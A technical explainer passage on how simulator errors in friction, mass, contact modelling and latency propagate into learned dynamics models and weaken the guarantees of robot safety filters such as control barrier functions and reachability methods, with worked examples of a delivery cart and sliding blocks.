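# Sim-to-real gaps in friction, mass, contact and latency, and the safety of learned dynamics models

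## Simulators, learned dynamics models and safety filters

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move when forces act on them. Roboticists design and train robots in simulators because simulated trials are cheap, run faster than real time and don't damage hardware. A safety filter runs on the robot itself, between the task controller and the motors. It predicts the effect of each command and changes the command if that effect would be unsafe. The prediction comes from a dynamics model, a function that gives the robot's next state from its current state and the command. Engineers can derive this function from physics or fit it to data. If the data come from a simulator, as they often do, the simulator's errors in friction, mass, contact and latency pass into the filter, which may then allow a command that is safe in simulation but dangerous on the real robot. How far engineers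 can rely on such a filter is still an open question.

### What a simulator computes

The state of a robot, in the simplest case, is a list of joint positions $q$ and joint velocities $v$. The simulator takes the state and the command at one instant, computes the state a few thousandths of a second later, and repeats. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the reference chapter for a physics engine common in robotics research, gives the equation of motion as

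$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau + J^\top f .$$

The matrix $M$ describes the robot's masses and their distribution. The term $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, and $\tau$ is the force from the motors and any other external force. The contact force is $f$, and $J^\top$ converts it into its effect on the joints.

Everything except $f$ is fairly routine to compute. Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ComFree-Sim*, divide a typical step into three stages. Collision detection finds which bodies touch, or are about to, and where. Contact resolution works out the forces at those places. Time integration then moves the state forward. Once the program has $f$, the acceleration is $\dot v = M^{-1}(\tau + J^\top f - c)$, and the standard update over a time step $\Delta t$ is

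$$v_{t+\Delta t} = v_t + \Delta t\,\dot v_t, \qquad q_{t+\Delta t} = q_t + \Delta t\,v_{t+\Delta t}.$$

The position update uses the new velocity, which makes the scheme more stable than one that uses the old velocity. Simulators differ in the details. DART, for example, corrects the velocities for contact just before it updates the positions, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

A simulation becomes unstable if its time step is too large, and takes much more computation for no useful gain in accuracy if the step is too small. *CENIC* (2025) traces the stepping method in most robot simulators, including MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and Drake, to computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. So a simulator would differ somewhat from the world even with perfect measurements of every mass and surface.

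Four quantities matter most here. The first is friction, the force that resists sliding between surfaces in contact. A stride that works on dry pavement can slip on wet leaves. Simulators usually reduce friction to a coefficient $\mu$, the largest sideways force a contact can carry divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. $M$ contains mass and inertia. Inertia depends on where the mass is as well as how much there is, so a suitcase is harder to swing when the books are packed far from the handle than when they are close to it.

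Contact occurs when two bodies touch, and it is awkward to simulate because the forces change suddenly. A table exerts no force on a mug being lowered towards it until they touch, then almost instantly exerts enough to stop it. The rules a simulator uses to compute such forces are called its contact model, and they bring mathematical difficulties of their own. Latency is the total delay from sensing, through computation, to the moment the motor force acts. A similar delay occurs in an unfamiliar shower, where the water responds late, so the person keeps turning the tap and the temperature overshoots.

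*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys how these errors show up on real robots. Wrong parameters make a robot overshoot or undershoot, and simplified contact models make it drop objects. Most simulators assume that a motor produces torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag and have dead zones. The torque a real motor can deliver also falls with the battery's voltage, but few simulators include the battery.

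### Learned models and learned policies

A dynamics model is a function $F$ with $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the command. A simulator fits this definition, but engineers still have reasons to train a neural network to stand in for it. A safety filter must finish its calculation before the next command is due, and many filters need the model's derivatives as well as its predictions. Derivatives are easy to compute for a network, whereas MuJoCo's contacts are not differentiable at their default settings.

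Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, show the fitting procedure on a simulated racing car. They draw starting states at random, draw steering and motor settings at random from the permitted range, hold each setting roughly constant for a short stretch, and record what the simulated car does. They use random commands, rather than a log of good driving, because the model has to capture the effect of any command the filter might consider. They then choose the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise, leaving out scaling factors,

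$$\sum \left\| F_\theta(x,u) - \dot x \right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \hat x^{\,j}_k - x^{\,j}_k \right\|^2 .$$

The model $F_\theta$ predicts the rate of change $\dot x$, which a numerical integrator turns into the next state. The first sum penalises errors at single instants. The second penalises the drift that builds up when the model runs for $K$ steps on its own predictions $\hat x$ along each recorded trajectory $j$. The simulator provides $\dot x$ exactly, but on hardware the engineers would have to estimate it from successive measurements or drop the first sum.

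A residual model is a halfway option in which the network learns only a correction to a simpler model. Aljalbout and colleagues cite an example from high-speed drone flight, where a network adds the aerodynamic forces that a standard propeller model leaves out.

Discussions of "sim-to-real" often confuse learned dynamics models with learned policies. A policy maps a state to a command, whereas a dynamics model only predicts the next state from a given state and command. A policy trained in simulation no longer uses the simulator once it is moved to a robot, but a safety filter that contains a dynamics model uses that model for every command while the robot runs.

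For the racing car, Vamsi and colleagues train one network as the dynamics model, a second to imitate an expert driver, and a third to score how safe each state is. If the second network imitates the expert poorly, the car drives badly but the filter can still intervene, whereas a poor dynamics model makes the filter's safety check unsound. Errors in the dynamics model also affect the third network, because its training labels come from emergency manoeuvres that the researchers simulate with that model.

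Most of the celebrated transfers from simulation to reality concern policies. Aljalbout and colleagues' examples include four-legged robots crossing rough ground and drones beating human champions at racing. These results are evidence that a behaviour transferred to the real robot, but much weaker evidence that predictions of the robot's next state were right.

### Two gaps

The survey has formulas for both things. The sim-to-real gap, as far as dynamics are concerned, is

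$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim \text{real}}\Big[ D\big( T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,u) \,\big\|\, T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid x,u) \big) \Big].$$

$T(\cdot \mid x,u)$ is the probability distribution of the next state given the present state and command, and $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. In words: take the states and commands that occur in the real world, compare what the simulator does next with what the world does next, and average the difference. (Aljalbout and colleagues call the whole mismatch the reality gap, and define a similar quantity for sensors.)

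The performance gap concerns one particular policy $\pi$. Let $J(\pi)$ be its expected return, meaning the sum of the rewards it collects over a run, with later rewards counting for less. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right| .$$

The performance gap can be small even when the model is inaccurate. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that transfer can succeed without an exact simulator, so long as the policy is robust to the differences. Engineers put much of their effort into making policies robust. In domain randomisation, for instance, they train the policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, so that it can handle an unfamiliar floor or payload. A policy with good feedback can also correct its own errors. Randomisation and feedback can both improve transfer without making any single simulator more accurate.

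Suppose a policy drives a delivery cart at 0.5 metres per second, and the friction coefficient is 0.6 in the simulator but 0.2 on the real floor. The shortest stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/(2 \times 9.81\,\mu)$, or about 2 centimetres in simulation and 6 on the floor. The cart stops close to its mark in both cases, so the returns are nearly equal and the performance gap is close to zero, even though the simulator's friction is three times too high. At 2 metres per second, the stopping distances are 34 centimetres in simulation and 102 on the floor. A filter that used the simulator's coefficient would allow that speed half a metre from a wall, where the real cart could not stop in time.

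A return reflects only the states a policy visits and the commands it sends, but a filter has to be right about commands that a sensible policy would seldom send, in states near the edge of what is safe. Even $G_{\text{dyn}}$ can mislead here because it averages over what happens in practice. If the robot rarely comes near the edge, large errors there barely change the average.

### Safety filters

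*Physical AI* (2026) describes a safety filter as two components, a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. The nominal controller, which proposes the commands, may be a learned policy, a conventional program or a person. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a modified F-16 flown by a human pilot. Over fourteen test scenarios in five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The filter needed a dynamics model, a function that scores safety, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight.

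The mathematics starts from a set of acceptable states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the safe set through a smooth function $h$ of the state:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, x : h(x) \ge 0 \,\}.$$

The set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, and that is what "safe" means in this literature. This is stricter than requiring the system to be clear of obstacles now. If a car is one metre from a wall and driving towards it at motorway speed, it has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision, so a useful safe set must exclude that state.

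Suppose the dynamics have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ is how the state would change with a command of zero and $g$ is how strongly the command acts. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available command $u$ satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary $h = 0$, so it may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues give a theorem to match: provided the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, any suitably continuous controller that always meets the condition makes $\mathcal{C}$ forward invariant.

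The filter enforces the condition by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step. Given the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$, it sends the motors

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| u - u_{\text{nom}} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The filter leaves the nominal command unchanged if it meets the constraint, and otherwise picks the nearest command that does. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly. This formulation assumes motors of unlimited strength. With realistic limits, the program may have no solution at some states, and a good deal of later work addresses that problem.

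For the cart, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed, $u$ the commanded acceleration and $a = 9.81\,\mu$ the hardest braking the floor allows. A natural choice is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. With $\alpha(h) = kh$, the condition works out as

$$u \le a\left( \frac{k h}{v} - 1 \right).$$

At 2 metres per second, with $\mu = 0.6$ and $k = 3$ per second, the cart may coast when it is a metre from the wall. At half a metre it must brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared, and at $h=0$ it must brake as hard as it can. Because $a$ depends on the friction coefficient, friction affects both the safe set and the limit on the command. If the command were a motor force instead of an acceleration, the cart's mass would also matter, through $g$. The condition guarantees safety for the $f$ and $g$ in the formula, and this guarantee applies to the real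 machine only to the extent that $f$ and $g$ describe it accurately.

Predictive filters look further ahead. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a filter that searches for a sequence of commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$. It keeps the first command as close as possible to the nominal command, while requiring the predicted states to stay within the constraints and end in a region already known to be safe. The dynamics model is an explicit constraint, $x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i)$, at each of the $N$ steps. If the filter finds no such sequence, it continues with the last one it found. The safety guarantee again depends on the model, and *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail.

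One response is to restrict the plan to regions where the model is reliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) train several networks on the same data and keep the plan where the networks' predictions agree. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that data are scarce, but it doesn't show whether the data are wrong. If all the networks learned from one simulator whose friction coefficient matches no real floor, their predictions can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

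Reachability-based filters do most of their work before the robot moves. They start from the states that count as failure and compute backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable, whatever the controller does, if disturbances are as bad as they can be. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how this reduces to a partial differential equation for a value function $V(x,t)$, which is negative inside the doomed region. The model enters through the term

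$$\max_{u}\,\min_{b}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,b),$$

in which $f$ is now the full dynamics, the controller picks $u$ to stay away from failure and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance $b$ to cause it. While the robot runs, the simplest such filter leaves the nominal controller alone until the state reaches the edge of the doomed region, then switches to the command that steers away from it fastest. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that the disturbance can also stand for uncertainty about the model, so the method has a natural place to put a margin for error, if someone can say how large the error is.

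The drawback is the amount of computation. The usual method solves the equation on a grid over all the state variables, so the work grows exponentially with their number. A hundred points along each of six variables makes a trillion grid points. Borquez and colleagues avoid the grid for a six-variable rocket by training a network to approximate $V$, which took about two hours on one graphics processor. Both methods compute $V$ from a fixed model of the physics, so engineers have to compute it again if the floor turns out to be more slippery than the model assumed.

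## Why contact and friction are hard to compute

Every filter described so far takes its dynamics model as given. When a robot touches something, the hardest part of that model to compute is the contact force $f$ in the equation of motion. No formula gives $f$ directly from the state and the command, because the force depends on how the bodies are about to move, and their motion depends on the force. A simulator has to solve for both at once, which requires rules about how touching surfaces can affect each other. The standard theory of rigid bodies has three such rules. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) concede that these rules are still hypotheses, but judge them better than the simplifications most simulators use.

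### Three laws and a block on a table

The Signorini condition concerns the direction perpendicular to the surfaces. Let $\phi$ be the gap between two bodies and $f_n$ the force pressing them apart. Solid bodies do not overlap, so $\phi \ge 0$. Surfaces push but, without glue, do not pull, so $f_n \ge 0$. A body also exerts no contact force across a gap, so at least one of the two quantities is zero. The shorthand for all this is

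$$0 \le \phi \;\perp\; f_n \ge 0 ,$$

which mathematicians call a complementarity condition.

Coulomb's law limits the friction force $f_t$, which acts along the surface, to at most the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the normal force $f_n$: $\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$. If the permitted contact forces (friction plus normal force) are drawn as arrows from the point of contact, they fill a cone that widens as $\mu$ grows. The law gives only an upper limit on friction, which is zero for a block at rest on a level table with nobody pushing it.

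The maximum dissipation principle, due to Jean Jacques Moreau, covers sliding. Of all the friction forces inside the cone, the one that acts is the one that removes energy fastest. It points straight against the sliding velocity $v_t$ and has full strength:

$$f_t = -\mu f_n \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|} .$$

A 2-kilogram block, treated as a single point so that it cannot tip, rests on a table with $\mu = 0.5$. It weighs 19.6 newtons, so friction can reach 9.8 newtons. If the block is pushed sideways with 5 newtons, friction balances the push and the block sticks. At 15 newtons, friction reaches its limit, and the remaining 5.2 newtons accelerate the block at 2.6 metres per second squared. An upward pull of 25 newtons lifts the block off the table, and both the normal force and friction vanish. With an upward pull of only 10 newtons, the table still supports 9.6 newtons, but the friction limit drops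 to 4.8 newtons, so a 5-newton sideways push is enough to move the block.

Whether a contact sticks or slides depends on a velocity that the simulator is still solving for, so it cannot determine in advance which case applies. For one contact, it can try the cases in turn, a method that *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) traces to Moreau and Michel Jean. Suppose the push is 15 newtons and the time step is 10 milliseconds. Without the table, the block would end the step moving down at 0.098 metres per second and sideways at 0.075. The downward motion would take it into the table, so it is not separating. Stopping it completely would take a force of 19.6 newtons upwards and 15 sideways, which lies outside the friction cone, so it is not sticking. It must therefore be sliding, with friction of 9.8 newtons and a final speed of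 0.026 metres per second.

Impacts are hard to compute for a different reason. Dropped from half a metre, the block reaches the table at 3.1 metres per second. Because a rigid block can't sink in even slightly, its downward motion must stop instantly, which would take an infinite force. The impulse, force multiplied by time, is still finite, at 6.3 newton-seconds if the block doesn't bounce. Spreading this impulse over a 1-millisecond step gives a force of about 6,300 newtons, while a 10-millisecond step gives 630. A model trained on simulated impact forces is therefore partly fitted to the step size.

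The three laws also don't determine how fast the block rebounds. The usual remedy is a coefficient of restitution $e$, which sets the rebound speed as a fraction of the impact speed. At $e = 0.3$ the block leaves the table at 0.94 metres per second. The jump in velocity is a problem for a safety filter whatever the value of $e$, because the control barrier condition depends on $\dot x$, and at a rigid impact the velocity has no finite rate of change.

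### Many contacts at once

Trying cases in turn works for one contact but not for a robot with many. A push at one corner of a box changes the velocity at every other corner. With $v^f$ for the contact velocities that would result from a step without contact forces, and $v^+$ for the velocities at the end of the real step,

$$v^+ = v^f + G f\,\Delta t, \qquad G = J M^{-1} J^\top .$$

The matrix $G$ describes how strongly a force at each contact moves every contact. Each contact can separate, stick or slide, so four contacts have 81 possible combinations of these states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In the early 1990s the computer scientist David Baraff proved that even deciding whether a set of sliding rigid bodies has a solution with finite contact forces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. His proof covers forces and accelerations at one instant,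 but Beker and colleagues report that no fast general algorithm is known for the version with time steps either.

Simulators therefore avoid listing combinations and treat the three laws as a single condition. Let $K$ be the friction cone, $\hat n$ the direction perpendicular to the surface, and $K^*$ the set of vectors that make an angle of at most 90 degrees with everything in $K$. Then the laws hold at a contact exactly when

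$$K \ni f \;\perp\; v^+ + \left( \frac{\phi}{\Delta t} + \mu \|v_t^+\| \right)\hat n \;\in K^* .$$

This is a nonlinear complementarity problem. The term $\mu\|v_t^+\|$, which Géry de Saxcé and Zhi-Qiang Feng introduced in 1991, makes the laws hold for sliding contacts but also makes the problem nonconvex. A convex problem is shaped like a bowl, so a program can go downhill from any starting point and reach the lowest value, but this may fail when the problem is nonconvex.

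Beker and colleagues explain the difficulty in more physical terms. The direction in which each contact slides and the most friction it can bear depend on the forces, which in turn depend on those directions and friction limits. If the directions and limits were known in advance, the simulator would only have to solve one routine convex problem.

### What engineers give up for speed

One shortcut is to replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, which makes the conditions linear. The velocity form of this problem always has a solution, and an algorithm from the 1960s finds it exactly in a finite number of steps. However, the pyramid makes friction depend on direction. If each of the two sideways components may separately reach $\mu f_n$, friction along the diagonal can be 41 per cent too strong. Maximum dissipation increases the error, because the force within the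 pyramid that removes the most energy is usually at a corner. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding along a straight line and found that the pyramid pushed it off course. Adding sides reduces the error but lengthens the computation.

A second shortcut, which Mihai Anitescu developed in the 2000s, keeps the cone and drops the term $\mu\|v_t^+\|$, which makes the problem convex. Sticking contacts behave as before. At a sliding contact that carries force, however, the condition now requires

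$$\frac{\phi}{\Delta t} + v_n^+ = \mu \|v_t^+\| ,$$

where $v_n^+$ is the speed at which the gap opens. Under the true laws the left side would be zero. Once the block has settled at a steady height, $v_n^+ = 0$ and the gap is

$$\phi = \Delta t\,\mu\,\|v_t^+\| .$$

With a time step of 2 milliseconds, $\mu = 0.5$ and a sliding speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 0.002 × 0.5 × 1 metres, or 1 millimetre. The block jumps up at half a metre per second for one step, then glides a millimetre above the table. The table still supports the block and slows it down, and the block sinks back as it loses speed. In Le Lidec and colleagues' simulations, a sliding cube bounced for this reason and lost energy at the wrong rate. A solver for the full laws closely matched the energy loss they had calculated by hand.

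They found that the error in the cube's path shrank in proportion to the time step, so smaller steps reduce the error but may not eliminate it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, quotes a warning from the paper on Drake's contact solver that the solver's gliding "unfortunately does not go away" as the step shrinks. Under the formula above, the gap would go to zero, so part of Drake's gap presumably comes from the softness that Drake also gives its contacts. Roboticists still disagree about whether the effect matters in practice. A millimetre of height hardly affects a cart's stopping distance, but it could determine whether a fingertip touches the edge of a thin object.

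Soft contact is itself a shortcut. In its oldest form, the simulator puts a spring and a damper at each contact, lets the bodies overlap, and computes the force from the depth of the overlap, so there is no complementarity problem to solve. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the 2-kilogram block sinks 2 millimetres into the table. A spring a thousand times stiffer reduces this to 2 micrometres, but the basic update from the previous section then becomes unstable for steps longer than about 0.9 milliseconds.

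Several current engines combine softness with the convex relaxation by adding a small positive matrix $R$ to $G$. This guarantees a single solution, which a solver can find quickly. But it also lets pressed surfaces overlap and removes static friction, because a softened contact transmits a sideways force only while something is moving. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slides slowly down however hard the fingers squeeze. By the same reasoning, a cart parked on a ramp would creep downhill.

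Real materials are soft too, so $R$ could in principle describe rubber or steel. Drake's developers derive $R$ from physical stiffness and damping. MuJoCo's developers scale it to $G$, which Le Lidec and colleagues say has no physical justification and only makes the problem easier to solve. As a result, Abuelsamen notes, a body at rest in MuJoCo sinks to a depth that does not depend on its mass. This overlap depends on a setting that somebody chose, and none of the 113 papers on hand control in the survey reports how large it is for a fingertip holding an object.

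The last shortcut is to stop the solver early. Many engines use a Gauss–Seidel solver, which visits the contacts one at a time, adjusts the force at each while holding the others fixed, and repeats. Each sweep takes little computation, and the forces stay within the friction limits whenever the solver stops, which suits a simulator with a fixed time limit. But corrections spread slowly from contact to contact, especially when light bodies support heavy ones. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a 1-gram cube, and the one-at-a-time solvers had still not converged after 10,000 sweeps. Solvers that treat all contacts together handled this stack, but each iteration took more computation.

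These errors do not cause problems in every task. The same researchers simulated a four-legged robot with a controller that replans continually. On flat ground with $\mu = 0.9$, the feet mostly did not slip, and the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On slippery ground ($\mu = 0.3$) with bumps of about 10 centimetres, the speeds under different contact models soon diverged. The experiment compared simulators only with each other, so it shows how much the choice of model matters, but not which model is closest to a real robot.

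### Which engine does what

The table follows the classification in Beker and colleagues' tutorial, which describes the engines as of late 2026, and adds details from Le Lidec and colleagues and from Abuelsamen. Each entry is only the closest match, because every engine has its own modifications.

| Engine | Treatment of the three laws | How the solver works | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, MJX, MuJoCo Warp | Convex relaxation with softened contact | All contacts together | Sliding bodies lift off; held objects creep |
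| Drake (SAP solver) | The same, with softness from physical stiffness and damping | All contacts together | The same |
| Chrono | Convex relaxation | Either way | Sliding bodies lift off |
| PhysX, used in Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab | Pyramid | One contact at a time | Friction depends on direction |
| Bullet, ODE, DART | Pyramid, or a separate limit on each friction component | Usually one contact at a time | Friction depends on direction |
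| RaiSim | Signorini and Coulomb, without maximum dissipation | One contact at a time | Friction is not exactly opposite to the motion |
| Siconos, Dojo, Simple, Kamino | All three laws | Varies | None from the laws, but the solver may not converge |

RaiSim prevents the lift-off by forcing the perpendicular velocity at a sliding contact to zero. With this change, its model no longer satisfies the maximum dissipation principle, and in Le Lidec and colleagues' tests a dragged cube slid faster in RaiSim's model than under the full laws. Kamino implements the full laws on graphics processors, where researchers run thousands of simulations in parallel to train policies. Most other engines built for that purpose use one of the approximations.

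An engine's name no longer reliably identifies its physics. Isaac Gym runs on PhysX 4 and Isaac Lab on PhysX 5, which handle the collision shapes of non-convex bodies differently. MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo, lacks a solver and a slip-correction step that the original has. Newton lets the user choose among several solvers with different contact rules, including MuJoCo Warp's. Isaac Lab has begun to offer Newton as an alternative to PhysX, so two experiments "in Isaac Lab" may contain different contact errors. Abuelsamen recommends that papers report the solver as well as the framework. Papers on safety filters need to report at least this much, because an engineer who doesn't know which solver produced the training data can't tell whether the model has learned lift-off, creep or lopsided friction from it.

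### Several answers, or none

In some situations the three laws have several solutions or none, so a simulator has no single correct answer to approximate.

In the mildest case, only the forces are undetermined. A box standing on four corners has to satisfy three balance equations, one for the total upward force and two for tipping, but it has four unknown forces. A 2-kilogram box stays still whether each corner carries 4.9 newtons or two opposite corners carry 9.8 each and the other two carry nothing. Sideways forces can also be undetermined, and Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers that handle contacts one at a time produced opposing sideways forces that stretched a cube while it stuck to the floor. They note that such cases are common throughout robotics, for example whenever a legged robot has more contacts than it needs. This doesn't affect a model that predicts only motion, but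 a filter meant to cap the force on one foot or fingertip would be relying on a number that the rigid-body equations don't determine.

A rigid-body model does not uniquely determine the motion after simultaneous impacts. Suppose three equal steel balls lie in a row, with the second and third at rest and touching, and the first hits the second at speed $v$ with no loss of energy. If the simulator handles the collisions one after another, the first two balls end at rest and the third leaves at $v$. If it applies the bounce rule to both contacts at once, the first ball rebounds at $v/3$ and the other two leave together at $2v/3$. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy. With real balls, the result depends on how the steel compresses and on gaps too small to see, but the rigid-body parameters include neither. The same ambiguity arises when a robot's foot lands on heel and toe together.

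The most famous case needs only one contact. In 1895 the French mathematician Paul Painlevé described sliding bodies for which Coulomb's law and rigidity contradict each other. A uniform rod will serve, with mass $m$ and half-length $l$, sliding across a table with its lower tip in front, like a stick of chalk pushed tip first along a blackboard. It makes an angle $\theta$ with the table and turns at a rate $\omega$. The upward acceleration of its tip works out as

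$$a_n = \frac{f_n}{m}\left( 1 + 3\cos^2\theta - 3\mu\sin\theta\cos\theta \right) + b, \qquad b = l\,\omega^2 \sin\theta - g .$$

While the tip touches the table, the Signorini condition becomes $0 \le a_n \perp f_n \ge 0$. Normally the bracket is positive, so a larger contact force $f_n$ increases the tip's upward acceleration $a_n$, and exactly one force satisfies the condition. The last term in the bracket comes from friction, which turns the rod so that its tip is driven into the table. With enough friction, this term outweighs the others and the bracket becomes negative.

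Let $m$ be 1 kilogram, $\mu = 1.5$ and $\theta$ about 63 degrees, which makes the bracket $-0.2$. If the rod is not turning, $a_n = -9.81 - 0.2 f_n$. Without a contact force the tip falls through the table, and any contact force drives it in faster, so no solution exists. If the rod turns fast enough that $b = 2$, the condition has two solutions. With zero force the tip lifts off, and with a force of 10 newtons it stays on the table. The rod's mass, shape, friction and velocity do not determine which one occurs.

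Mechanicians argued over the contradiction for years, most intensely between 1905 and 1910. According to Beker and colleagues, they eventually agreed that Coulomb's law is inconsistent with perfect rigidity when time is continuous, and they proposed either letting the bodies deform slightly or letting velocity jump even without a collision. Simulators that work with impulses over a time step allow such jumps. In 1998 the mathematician David Stewart proved, at least for a single contact, that solutions of one such scheme approach a true solution as the step shrinks, so Painlevé's examples have solutions if velocity can jump. With time steps, the full laws have no solution mainly when bodies are wedged between opposing surfaces.

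Even after the repair, several motions can satisfy the laws. The result then depends on the solver's starting guess and, for Gauss–Seidel solvers, on the order in which the program visits the contacts. Softened contact makes the answer unique, but the answer depends on $R$. If $R$ is chosen arbitrarily, a network trained on the output learns the effects of that choice as if they were physics.

Mathematically, therefore, masses, shapes, friction coefficients and restitution coefficients do not always determine what happens next. When they don't, measuring them better would not help, because the outcome also depends on how the materials deform and exactly when contact occurs.

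No theorem determines how often a robot meets such a case. For the uniform rod, the paradox requires a friction coefficient above 4/3, which is more than most dry surfaces provide. But the threshold depends on how the mass is distributed. If the moment of inertia about the centre is $\kappa m l^2$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $2\sqrt{\kappa(\kappa+1)}$. A uniform rod has $\kappa = 1/3$. A rod with most of its weight near the middle, at $\kappa = 0.1$, has a threshold of 0.66, which rubber on a dry floor can exceed. Simultaneous impacts don't require unusual friction. They only require two contacts to close within the same brief moment, which may happen whenever a flat foot or a box lands level.

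## How errors in friction, mass and delay break a filter's guarantee

A barrier condition keeps a robot in its safe set only if the real robot moves as the model predicts. Suppose the delivery cart from the first section is travelling at 4 metres per second, and the filter assumes a friction coefficient of 1.0, but the real floor is dusty and its coefficient is 0.7. The shortest stopping distance, $v^2/(2\times 9.81\,\mu)$, is 0.82 metres in the model and 1.17 metres on the real floor. If the brakes also act 0.1 seconds after the filter sends its command, the cart travels another 0.4 metres and needs 1.57 metres in all.

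A box now falls into the cart's path, 1.0 metre ahead. The filter computes a margin of $h = d - v^2/(2a) = 0.18$ metres, although the cart can no longer stop in time. With $k = 3$ per second, the filter commands braking at about 8.5 metres per second squared. The floor allows only 6.9, so the cart hits the box at 1.5 metres per second, or at 2.8 with the delay as well. The filter's commands satisfy the barrier condition until the collision, but only for a floor with a friction coefficient of 1.0.

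A filter with the wrong friction coefficient could pass many ordinary tests, then fail when an obstacle appears late or someone raises $k$ to make the cart quicker. If the cart approaches a wall from far away with $k = 3$, the filter starts to brake at 2.15 metres and never commands more than about 5.6 metres per second squared, which is achievable on the dusty floor. With $k = 20$, the filter lets the cart hold 4 metres per second until the wall is 1.02 metres away, and the cart hits the wall at nearly 2 metres per second even without a delay.

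### The guarantee with an error in it

Let $e(x,u)$ be the model error, the true rate of change of the state minus the rate the model predicts. The true rate of change of $h$ then has two parts:

$$\dot h = \underbrace{\nabla h\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)}_{\text{predicted}} + \underbrace{\nabla h\cdot e(x,u)}_{\text{error}} .$$

The filter controls only the predicted part, which it keeps at or above $-\alpha(h)$. An error that moves the robot parallel to the boundary of the safe set does no harm, because its product with the gradient is zero. Suppose an engineer can show that the harmful part is never worse than some number $\varepsilon$, so that $\nabla h\cdot e \ge -\varepsilon$. With the linear choice $\alpha(h) = kh$,

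$$\dot h \ge -kh - \varepsilon .$$

The next step compares $h$ with the solution of the same relation with an equals sign, an argument that Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functionals*, use to prove the original guarantee. It gives

$$h(t) \;\ge\; -\frac{\varepsilon}{k} + \left( h(0) + \frac{\varepsilon}{k} \right) e^{-kt} .$$

A robot that starts in the safe set has $h(0)\ge 0$, so $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon/k$. The guarantee therefore covers the set $h \ge -\varepsilon/k$, which extends past the safe set $h \ge 0$ by a margin in $h$ proportional to the error bound. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, derive a set of this form for disturbances that enter through the command.

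The formula works best on a gentle slope. Suppose the cart has the right friction coefficient, but the floor falls by 1 metre in 20, which adds a forward acceleration of 0.49 metres per second squared. The gradient of $h$ with respect to speed is $-v/a$, so the error lowers $h$ at a rate of $0.05v$, or at most 0.2 metres per second. With $k=3$, the formula allows an overrun of 7 centimetres. A cart that brakes as hard as it can from the edge of the safe set overruns by 4 centimetres.

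The friction error is larger. While $h \ge 0$, the filter may command a deceleration of up to 9.81 metres per second squared, but friction with the floor may provide only 6.87, so $\varepsilon$ is $0.3v$, or 1.2 metres per second. At $k = 3$ the enlarged set reaches 40 centimetres past the front of the box. The inequality still holds, but it no longer rules out a collision. With nothing in the way, the cart would stop 17 centimetres too far forward.

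The formula predicts that raising $k$ to 20 would cut the overrun to 6 centimetres, but the real cart would run 25 centimetres past the wall's position if the wall were not there. Once $h$ is negative, the filter commands braking above 9.81, and the difference between that command and the braking the floor can supply keeps growing, so 1.2 no longer bounds it. A larger $k$ reduces the overrun only if the robot can brake as hard as the filter commands.

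For a dynamics model learned in a simulator, the error has two sources:

$$e = (\text{real robot} - \text{simulator}) + (\text{simulator} - \text{network}) .$$

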